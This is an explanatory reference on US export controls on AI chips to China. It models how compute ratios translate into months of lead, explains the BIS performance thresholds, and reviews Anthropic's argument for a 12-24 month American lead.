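# Export controls on AI chips as a way to make the US lead over China last

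## What an AI lead is and how chip controls could lengthen it

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it ships certain goods to certain countries. The government can refuse the licence, and a policy of refusing licences for the most powerful AI chips amounts to a ban. The United States has applied such controls to China since October 2022. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues) describes the first round, which covered the most powerful chips for training language models and chipmaking machinery. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules and has since revised their technical thresholds.

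One aim of the export controls is to prolong the American lead in AI. American companies have built most of the leading models, but other developers, many of them Chinese, have tended to match each new level of capability within months and with less hardware. Whether the controls can make the lead last depends on the kind of lead and on how developers turn hardware into capability.

### Compute, algorithms and the frontier

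Compute is the processing power available to train and run AI models, and it comes from large numbers of specialised chips. OpenAI needed about 25,000 graphics processors to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an essay by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *Trends in AI* (2026), a page of statistics from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that led the market in 2023.

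The frontier is the most capable models that exist at a given date. Because it moves, a lead is naturally measured by the months between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. Epoch AI scores models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. The first Chinese model to reach that score, Z.ai's GLM-5.1, came out in April 2026, so the lag at that level was eight months.

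That measure is backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 distinguishes it from a forward-looking measure, the time the follower will still need to reach today's frontier, which requires a forecast. scaling01 also points out that observable progress comes in discrete steps. The measured lag therefore shrinks when the follower releases a model and grows when the leader does, regardless of what is happening inside the laboratories.

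Developers can improve models through algorithmic progress as well as through more compute. Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same capability with less compute, and by convention the term also includes better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, compares two OpenAI models that took about the same amount of compute to train. The small model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, does much better than GPT-3, from 2020, on a broad test of academic knowledge.

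Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Doubling the efficiency of its algorithms therefore increases a developer's effective compute as much as doubling its number of chips.

### Why followers catch up

A fast follower is a developer that reaches each new level soon after the leader, and at lower cost, by learning from what the leader has done. *Are open models catching up*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance and pulls ahead, then others work out what the advance was, rebuild it and close the gap. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

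Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how followers can learn from researchers who change employers, from gossip, and by reconstructing methods from public information. Sometimes learning that something is possible is enough to start others working on it. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other laboratories had reasoning models, some trained with several times less compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Followers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation.

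Most of these channels run in both directions, though, since the leader also reads the follower's papers and hires its staff. Ho concludes that when both sides gain equally from a new technique, a tenfold gap in compute remains a tenfold gap.

### Two meanings of a durable lead

A government might want its lead to last in either of two senses. It might want to keep one capability to itself permanently, or it might accept that the rival will eventually get every capability and try to keep the rival a fixed number of months behind as both sides advance.

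*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why the first ambition fails and the second can succeed. Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. An image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost about $5 in 2021, because hardware got cheaper and algorithms improved. As the cost falls, more developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer gets more performance for the same money (the performance effect).

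Suppose three developers with large, medium and small budgets all want some "Capability X". The large developer reaches it first. As efficiency improves, the medium one can afford it, and eventually the small one can too. But by then the same gains have taken the large developer well past X, to things the others cannot yet do, so the capability has spread without changing the order of the three developers.

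Chip controls work by making chips scarcer and more expensive, which cannot keep a single capability from rivals indefinitely. At most, they can help the leader keep reaching new capabilities first. That may still be worth having. Pilz and colleagues argue that defences against dangerous uses of AI depend on the time between a leader's discovery of a harmful capability and its spread to others, and that even a slim advantage can bring outsized rewards where rivals compete head to head. They add that the lead disappears if performance in a field reaches a ceiling, because followers then catch up.

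They write performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where f_h is the rate at which an investment of i dollars buys computation and f_a is the rate at which algorithms convert that computation into performance. In their basic version, every developer faces the same two rates. A chip control makes f_h worse for Chinese companies. A company barred from the newest chips pays more for each unit of computation, or cannot get the quantity it needs at any price, but it can still use published algorithms. This handicap tends to grow as chips improve. By Epoch AI's figures, the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023, with much of the recent gain coming from a single new generation of Nvidia chips.

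In his CSIS essay, Harithas treats the controls as half of a strategy. They hold down China's compute while American industrial policy and partnerships abroad increase US compute. He sees the goal as raising the barrier to entry so high that improvised supplies no longer suffice. In his view, this doesn't require a perfect embargo, because what matters is the ratio between the two sides' compute.

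### A formula for the lag

A simple model turns that ratio into months. It is this reference's own illustration and not a published forecast. Four quantities enter it:

- c, the factor by which each side's compute grows in a year
- a, the factor by which algorithms improve in a year
- R, the compute ratio, meaning the leader's compute divided by the follower's
- d, the age in years of the follower's algorithms compared with the leader's

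Effective compute then grows by a factor of c × a each year on both sides. At any given date the follower has R times less physical compute, and its older algorithms are a^d times less efficient, so its effective compute is smaller by a factor of R × a^d. The lag t, in years, is the time that growth needs to make up that factor:

(c × a)^t = R × a^d

Taking logarithms gives t = (ln R + d × ln a) / (ln c + ln a).

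If c = 4 and a = 3, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. If the follower's algorithms are also fully up to date (d = 0), a leader with four times the follower's compute is about 6.7 months ahead, and one with eleven times the compute is about 11.6 months ahead. Each doubling of the compute ratio R adds a little over three months.

Both growth rates are on the low side, which lengthens the estimated lags. Epoch AI's current figure for growth in training compute is fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The value of a comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which found that algorithms alone double effective compute every 8.4 months, or increase it about 2.7-fold a year. Ho's more recent best guess is nearer tenfold, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. However, a lower c may be better when R compares whole countries rather than single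 training runs, because the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5-fold a year.

| Growth rates | Lag at R = 4 | Lag at R = 11 | Each doubling of R adds | Algorithms six months old add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 4, a = 3 | 6.7 months | 11.6 months | 3.3 months | 2.7 months |
| c = 5, a = 3 | 6.1 months | 10.6 months | 3.1 months | 2.4 months |
| c = 2.5, a = 3 | 8.3 months | 14.3 months | 4.1 months | 3.3 months |
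| c = 5, a = 10 | 4.3 months | 7.4 months | 2.1 months | 3.5 months |

The lag stays the same as long as the ratio of the leader's chips to the follower's does. If the leader goes from 100,000 chips to 400,000 while the follower goes from 25,000 to 100,000, the difference quadruples from 75,000 chips to 300,000, but the lag stays at 6.7 months. The ratio of two countries' chip counts is therefore a better measure of the lead than the difference.

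The lag lengthens only if R or d grows. Chip controls can raise R, while secrecy about methods and limits on distillation can raise d. Raising R lengthens the lag slowly because the lag depends on the logarithm of R. At the first pair of rates, a one-year lag requires a ratio of 12, and a two-year lag requires 144. At those rates, any source that doubles the follower's compute, whether smuggling, renting, domestic manufacture or licensed purchase, shortens the lag by about 3.3 months.

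A control can make R grow year after year by slowing the follower's purchases. If the leader's compute still grows fourfold a year but the follower's grows only threefold, and algorithms also improve threefold a year, the follower's effective compute grows ninefold a year. Its lag is then 7.6 months when R is 4, and 9.1 months a year later, when R has risen to 5.3. Even a control that stopped the follower's compute from growing would not keep a capability exclusive. Starting from R = 11, the follower would reach the leader's present level in about 26 months through better algorithms alone, though it would by then be much further behind the frontier.

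Faster progress shortens the lag in months for the same compute ratio, as the last row of the table shows. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures on how well 13 of its models predict a fixed body of the company's own code. The prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then. If followers share in that acceleration, a given compute ratio now gives a lead of fewer months than it did before. If only OpenAI and its closest American rivals have accelerated, the two sides no longer improve at the same rate and the lag grows.

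A shorter lag does not necessarily mean a smaller advantage, because the follower still has R times less effective compute at any moment. The frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A six-month lag is therefore now a gap of about seven points, rather than the three it would be at the slower pace.

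### What the formula leaves out

The most awkward simplification is R itself, because its value depends on whose compute one counts. Harithas projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one before accounting for the American chips' better quality. The ratio can be far larger for single companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. At the first pair of rates, a ratio of 3 gives a lag of 5.3 months, and a ratio of 10 gives 11.1 months.

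Harithas thinks the number of chips China can gather in one place for one laboratory matters, not the national total, because a frontier model comes from one very large training run. China can gather enough chips for that run while far behind overall, so R for the run could be close to 1. He judged that China could already match clusters of 100,000 chips and could probably reach several hundred thousand, but that the approach would fail once a single model needed millions. That point looks closer now than when he wrote, given the size of Colossus 2, although a data centre's whole capacity need not go into one run.

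Companies also don't use all their compute to make better models. Some of it goes to serving users and some to experiments, which use more compute at AI laboratories than final training runs do. If a leader has eleven times the follower's compute but uses half of it to serve customers, while the follower has few customers and uses a tenth, the ratio of compute left for research falls to about 6, and the lag falls from 11.6 months to 8.7. Outsiders rarely know the real split. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the company thinks the public should be able to track.

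The formula also treats algorithms and compute as independent, but they probably are not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that many measured efficiency gains came from running a few innovations at ever larger scale, which favours whoever has the most chips. Discovering new methods also takes compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models the pace of software progress as proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Under that equation, a follower with equal staff, a tenth of the compute and no ability to copy would improve its algorithms at roughly a third of the leader's pace. Both points suggest that a high R helps the leader more than the formula implies.

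Distillation shortens the lead because it helps the follower and does little for the leader. Ho tentatively guesses that it shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. If distillation cut the compute the follower needs by a factor of three, a tenfold gap would act like a 3.3-fold one, and the lag would drop from 11.1 months to 5.8. Most plausible changes in chip supply would have a smaller effect, but Ho himself calls the evidence on distillation patchy.

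American and Chinese AI companies also differ in talent and money. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice what DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, pays, even after adjusting for purchasing power. China's six leading AI firms together take in about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a report by Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho that is summarised on Ho's Epoch AI page. With so much less revenue, Chinese firms might buy fewer chips than American ones even without export controls, so one cannot attribute the whole of any compute gap to the controls.

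## The October 2022 rule and its successors

Before 2022 the United States ran its technology controls on a sliding scale. It tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and let rivals buy better goods as its own improved. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected that approach three weeks before the first chip rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he argued that in advanced logic and memory chips the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He added that the sanctions on Russia earlier that year had shown export controls could also wear down an adversary's forces over time.

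Keeping a rival two chip generations behind affects the compute ratio R differently from setting a fixed ceiling on performance. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the 16-bit computing power of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years. If a generation lasts two years, a rival two generations behind buys chips about one-seventh as powerful as the best, and that ratio stays the same over time. Under a fixed ceiling, the gap between the best chips and those the rival can buy grows by about 60% a year. If the rival cannot make up the difference by using more chips, R grows too.

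The official case for the rule was military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cites China's use of advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its citizens. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, gives AI itself a more central role. He describes officials who had followed the "scaling laws", the observation that models improve predictably with larger training runs. If those laws held, anyone without the best chips would fall behind.

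Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* describes a January 2026 article by Sullivan and Tal Feldman. They argue that many decisions about chip controls depend on whether AI progress accelerates towards superintelligence or levels off. If it accelerates, they would tighten controls on every layer of the supply chain.

### How the chip thresholds work

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and score at least 4,800 on a measure of computing power that BIS later named total processing performance (TPP). The link speed matters because a large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips, which must constantly pass results to each other. BIS reviewed most licence applications under a presumption of denial.

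The formula for TPP is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do per second, in trillions. Each operation is a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in running a neural network. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length stops a maker from changing the score by quoting a different format. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. BIS uses a chip's highest score and ignores the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros.

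Nvidia's specifications give the H100 about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 494.5 MacTOPS, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. The H200 has the same TPP because it uses the same processor, with more and faster memory. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368, or 15% of the H100's.

Because the 2022 rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could comply by slowing the links. It sold China the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with the same TPP but links of 400 gigabytes per second. A Chinese laboratory could still get the full computing power of the best American chip if its engineers could work around the slower links.

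The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this route in October 2023. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that link speed would no longer be a criterion. A chip would need a licence if its TPP reached 4,800, or if its TPP reached 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) reached 5.92.

The density test addresses an obvious workaround, buying many small chips instead of a few large ones. If Nvidia cut an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below a limit of 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4. To lower the density, a designer has to spread the same computing power over more silicon, which makes each unit of computation more expensive.

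A second band covers somewhat weaker data-centre chips. It starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Sellers must notify BIS before shipping these chips to China, and BIS has 25 days to let the sale proceed or require a licence. The H20 falls below this band too. Its TPP is 2,368, so the density limit of 3.2 applies, and its density is 2.9.

| Nvidia chip | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | TPP | Performance density | Caught by the 2022 thresholds | Caught by the 2023 thresholds |
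|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | 15,824 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | 15,824 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H200 | 900 | 15,824 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | No |

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's B300, the strongest chip available in the United States in their data, has 3.54 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H800, the best chip exportable to China under the 2022 thresholds. The later thresholds widened the gap to 23.6 times. It fell back to 3.54 times when Washington agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has the same TPP as the H800.

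Buyers can partly make up for weak chips by buying more of them, so their cost disadvantage is smaller than the performance gap between individual chips. The B300 delivers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20, and 2.57 times as much as the H200. TPP also leaves out memory size and speed, which matter a great deal for AI. It therefore understates how good the H20 is, particularly for running trained models.

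### Memory, foundries and the AI Diffusion Rule

The next round, in December 2024, restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Chinese companies that design their own AI chips still need HBM. The limit is a memory bandwidth of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the stack. Del Sozzo and colleagues read this as generally permitting HBM2, an eight-year-old standard, and restricting everything newer. The limit does not apply to HBM already packaged with a processor, so it hindered Chinese chip designers without stopping sales of the H20.

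In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules for foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs. A foundry often cannot tell who will use a chip. According to AI Frontiers, a shell company working with Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, had obtained over two million chips from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC by the end of 2024. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025) requires foundries to presume that any advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip. A foundry can overcome the presumption with a performance statement from an approved or authorised designer, or with evidence that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

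The AI Diffusion Rule, also issued in January 2025, was the most ambitious of the series. It extended the licence requirement for exports of the most powerful chips, which had covered China and other countries of concern, to the whole world, with exemptions for close allies and caps on sales to most other countries. It also introduced the first controls on the weights, or trained parameters, of certain advanced closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule aimed to regulate the global spread of advanced models and large clusters of chips. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

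That decision left narrower rules to deal with much of the problem of Chinese companies using chips outside China. The 2023 revision already required a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were to be installed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running them in data centres abroad. It also asks for comments on how to regulate companies that rent out computing power.

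### Chipmaking machines and the allies

The October 2022 rule also restricted advanced chipmaking equipment, because a ban on chips would soon achieve little if China could buy the machines to make its own. It required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. BIS broadened the list of restricted machines in October 2023.

The United States needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation to keep advanced chipmaking equipment from China. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and cost more than $100 million each. In 2018, Washington began pressing the Netherlands to withhold them from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Without that pressure, Miller writes in AI Frontiers, China would have received its first EUV machine in 2019. Japan also makes advanced chipmaking equipment, and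 both countries later adopted controls similar to the American ones. KubeDojo's *The Chip War*, an online history, dates the Japanese controls to July 2023 and the Dutch ones to September 2023. So for most of a year after the October 2022 rule, Chinese chipmakers could order some equipment from Japan and the Netherlands that American companies could no longer sell them.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. US export controls apply to it through the foreign direct product rule, which covers some goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. TSMC therefore needs a US licence to make a restricted chip for a Chinese customer, even if the chip never enters the United States.

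### Why the effect arrives late

Export controls apply to new sales, but a laboratory can keep training models on the chips it already has. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knew that buyers would rush to beat any deadline, so it put the equipment controls into force on the day it released the October 2022 rule and the chip controls two weeks later. When companies complained that they had no time to prepare, BIS replied that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers acquire key machines and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

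Because of the H800, Chinese companies could still legally buy chips with the same TPP as the H100 for about a year after the first rule. Barath Harithas, whose CSIS estimates appeared in the previous section, counts 790,000 A800s and H800s bought before the 2023 ban, with confirmed sales to Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. DeepSeek reportedly trained its best-known models on a few thousand H800s. Its success in early 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the October 2023 controls, whose thresholds would have stopped those purchases.

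AI chips stay useful for several years, which further delays a control's effect. Suppose a control stopped all of the follower's new purchases when the leader had four times as much compute, and none of the follower's chips wore out. At the growth rates for national chip stocks (compute up 2.5-fold a year, algorithms improving threefold), the lag on that day would be 8.3 months, the same as without the control. A year later the leader would have 10 times the follower's compute and the lag would be 13.7 months. After two years the lag would be 19.2 months. Some chips get past real controls, so the actual lag would grow more slowly. It also takes months to train and release a model after the chips are installed.

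Controls on machines take the longest to have an effect, since a factory must install the machines, learn to use them and then produce chips in volume. SMIC did not get an EUV machine in 2019, and the lack of one was still limiting China's output of AI chips in 2025. An assessment of the machine controls after two or three years would have missed most of their effect. The delay also works against Washington when it loosens a rule, since chips that China buys in one year can support its laboratories long after Washington reverses the decision.

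### Estimates of the compute gap

Harithas used shipment figures from SemiAnalysis to project that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million at the end of 2025. The American total is made up of 13.26 million chips at AI laboratories and the largest cloud companies, including chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and 1.05 million at smaller cloud providers and commercial data centres. The Chinese total consists of the 790,000 A800s and H800s, 1.9 million H20s and similar chips expected over 2024 and 2025, and 1.9 million Huawei chips over the same two years. Harithas left out smuggled chips, which he thought too hard to count, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

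This count is flawed because it weights every chip equally. By TPP, 1.9 million H20s are equivalent to only about 284,000 H100s, but many of the American chips are also weaker than an H100. The threefold ratio probably understates the real gap, but the size of the understatement depends on each country's mix of chips, which can't be determined from the totals.

The number of Huawei chips is also uncertain. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. AI Frontiers compares this with the roughly one million downgraded Nvidia chips that China reportedly imported in 2024. Replacing Harithas's 1.9 million with 200,000 raises the ratio from 3.1 to about 5. The lag, at fourfold growth in compute and threefold growth in algorithms, rises from 5.5 months to 7.7. This is a high estimate because Lutnick's figure covers a single year and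 presumably leaves out the chips that Huawei's partner got from TSMC.

Later sources give overall figures but no new count for each country. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report that the United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and will fall to 2.2% in 2027. If that estimate is right, the gap in new supply is much wider than the gap in chips already installed, and China's position depends heavily on how many foreign chips it can still get.

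### China without the controls

These numbers don't measure the effect of the controls, since American companies might have had far more chips anyway. In AI Frontiers, Miller considers what would have happened if the 2019 EUV sale had gone through. SMIC would probably have bought many more machines, and the Chinese government would have put more money into the company. SMIC would then have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC and ahead of Samsung and Intel. Western competitors, expecting lower profits, would have invested less. Chinese memory makers would have found it easier to make the best HBM.

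This is a historian's judgement and not a model, but the first step, that SMIC wanted an EUV machine and did not get one, is solid. The later steps are less certain because owning EUV machines does not guarantee good output. Samsung and Intel both have them and have struggled to match TSMC. Most of the effect in this counterfactual also comes from a Dutch decision made three years before the October 2022 rule, and the counterfactual gives much less support to the ban on selling chips.

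Miller is cautious about that ban. He says hardware limits have "not really" held back the quality of Chinese models. When he wrote in July 2025, American and Chinese models looked fairly evenly matched on standard tests. A Chinese model later took eight months to match GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, which suggests a somewhat larger gap. He sees more signs that Chinese companies have trouble serving users. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after its R1 model became popular, presumably because it lacked chips. But he also cites reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused, many of them in badly run data centres, so poor management may explain part of the shortage.

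Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any gap due to export controls will last. They cite Britain, which tried to keep textile machinery and the knowledge of it at home during the industrial revolution but failed to stop either from reaching the United States and continental Europe. The example is good evidence that a particular technology eventually spreads, but weaker evidence against a policy whose makers expect the spread and want only to keep the rival some months behind. Del Sozzo and colleagues recommend heavy investment in frontier research, which would raise R from the American side.

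### Enough chips for one laboratory

Harithas objects to relying on national chip totals because they matter less if Beijing pools its chips for one laboratory. He compares this to nuclear deterrence, where a country needs enough weapons but not necessarily as many as its rival. China has a programme for pooling computing power, the National Unified Computing Power Network, which aims to put 60% of its capacity in designated hubs.

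The objection has merit as long as the largest training runs use a small share of a country's chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the American standard when Harithas wrote, has the same total processing performance as about 670,000 H20s, which China could assemble. Harithas expects pooling weaker chips to stop working as training runs grow, and expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030.

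Epoch AI's growth rates give a rough date for when a country would need all its AI chips to match the largest training run. Training compute for leading models grows about fivefold a year, while the computing power of AI chips sold grows about 2.5-fold, so the share of a country's stock needed to match the largest run doubles every year. A country that needs a tenth of its chips today would need all of them in a little over three years. A leader with three times the follower's compute would reach the same limit only about 19 months later, and from then on its largest runs could grow no faster than its stock of chips. A larger ratio between the two countries' compute would lengthen that interval, so national totals matter even if the race is between single laboratories.

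China's own chip stock gives a sense of how near that limit is. On the generous assumption that every A800 and H800 in Harithas's count, and every Huawei chip, is as powerful as an H100, China had just under 3 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 alone has 1.5 million, so matching that one site would have taken about half of China's stock at that time. China has added chips since.

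Even before concentration reaches its limit, chips that Beijing assigns to one enormous run are unavailable to other laboratories, to paying customers and for the experiments that produce better algorithms. The favoured laboratory might have an R close to 1 for its final training run and a much higher R for the research leading up to it. Harithas sees two ways around this for China. It could train one model across several distant data centres, which it is reportedly already trying to do, or find algorithms that need far less compute.

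## Anthropic's proposal for a lead of 12 to 24 months

Among AI developers, Anthropic has made the fullest case that chip controls can produce a lasting lead. In *2028*, a policy paper published on 14 May 2026, it said the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" in frontier capabilities if they tighten the controls and stop Chinese companies from copying American models. The company put the existing lead at several months or more.

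### The steps of the argument

Anthropic's argument starts from China's shortage of AI chips. China has talented AI researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but Anthropic holds that these are of little use without enough chips to train models and serve customers. Some Chinese executives also describe chips as their main constraint. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi, then a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, who in May 2025 called the limited supply of graphics cards the most severe problem. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said in July 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on shipments of advanced chips.

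Money is a problem for other Chinese companies, though. Kyle Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that both limited capital and the export controls constrain Chinese laboratories. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Anthropic concedes that Chinese laboratories lack revenue and capital as well as chips.

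Anthropic argues that Chinese models are closer to American ones than China's chip shortage would suggest because Chinese laboratories have access to American chips and models. They get the chips by smuggling them or by using them in foreign data centres. They acquire American know-how by distilling the models through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and they also use the models as tools in their own research. Chan accepts that distillation happens but thinks it can improve a model only to a limited extent, and he credits Chinese laboratories with real innovations of their own. If he is right, ending this access would widen the gap by less than Anthropic expects.

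The third step is that closing these channels would turn the American advantage in chips into an advantage in models. Anthropic cites a study which estimates that if the United States strengthened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. This estimate assumes the policies Anthropic wants, so it does not measure the gap in May 2026.

The last step is that the lead compounds. Laboratories find better algorithms by running experiments on chips, so the side with more compute should also improve its algorithms faster, which lets each of its chips do more useful work. Anthropic expects this effect to strengthen as models do more of the research themselves. A company could then use its spare chips to run models as researchers instead of hiring people, and the company with the best model would have the best researchers. If this step holds, closing the leaks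 would keep the lead growing rather than raise it only once.

### Two scenarios and three requests

In Anthropic's first scenario for 2028, Washington has closed the leaks, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American laboratory releases a greatly improved model in 2028, China has no similar model until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, and Chinese companies compete for customers only in a few autocracies. The United States can use its advantage to press Beijing for cooperation on AI and trade.

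In the second scenario, Washington has loosened the controls or failed to close the loopholes, and Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. China adopts AI faster than the United States does, in both its economy and its armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres abroad that use older chips and run second-tier models. They can spare those chips because American chips, whether licensed, smuggled or rented, meet much of the demand within China.

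To reach the first scenario, Anthropic wants tighter rules and more money for enforcement against smuggling, the use of controlled chips in foreign data centres, and sales of chipmaking equipment. It also wants Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and the government to help American laboratories share information about them. Finally, it wants the government to keep promoting American AI abroad, so that Chinese companies have fewer opportunities to establish themselves there.

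The two scenarios leave out many possible outcomes. Anthropic says the countries compete on four fronts: the quality of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad and political stability through the economic transition. One side could be ahead on some fronts and behind on others. China's models might be 18 months behind America's, for example, but be used more widely in Chinese factories than the newer models are in American companies. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that several other outcomes are more likely than either of Anthropic's two.

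### The January 2025 essay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, made the argument before the paper was published. In early January 2025 they called for strong export controls in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). They thought AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering by 2027.

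Weeks later DeepSeek released R1, a cheap reasoning model that came close to American ones, and many people took it as proof that the controls had failed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied that efficiency gains do not reduce demand for chips, because when a new method halves the cost of a given level of performance, laboratories spend as much or more to get a smarter model. He guessed that such methods were improving efficiency about fourfold a year. He still expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

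Amodei thought that if China could get millions of chips, both countries would have such systems, and China might then pull ahead by directing more of its talent and capital to military uses. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have the systems, at least for a time. He was unsure how long that would last. But in an earlier version of the compounding step, he argued that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help to build better AI.

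The essay and the paper differ on leaks. In 2025 Amodei was not worried by DeepSeek's reported 50,000 Nvidia chips, some of them probably smuggled. He argued that a buyer can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that the controls were never meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. He took no position on distillation. Sixteen months later Anthropic blamed leaked chips and distillation for how close the race was. The change makes sense if the aim has moved from keeping China below a threshold of millions of chips to keeping it a certain number of months behind, because leaks too small to lift a laboratory over that threshold can still shorten its lag.

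### The compute ratio the lead would need

Under the lag formula from the first section, an 11-fold compute ratio gives a lead of 11.6 months, just under the bottom of Anthropic's range. This assumes that compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms improve threefold a year, and both sides use the same methods. The top of the range is much harder to reach, because a 12-month lead takes a 12-fold ratio and a 24-month lead takes the square of that, or 144-fold.

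| Growth rates | Ratio for 12 months | Ratio for 24 months | Ratio for 24 months if the follower's methods are a year old |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 4, a = 3 | 12 | 144 | 48 |
| c = 4, a = 4 (Amodei's 2025 guess for a) | 16 | 256 | 64 |
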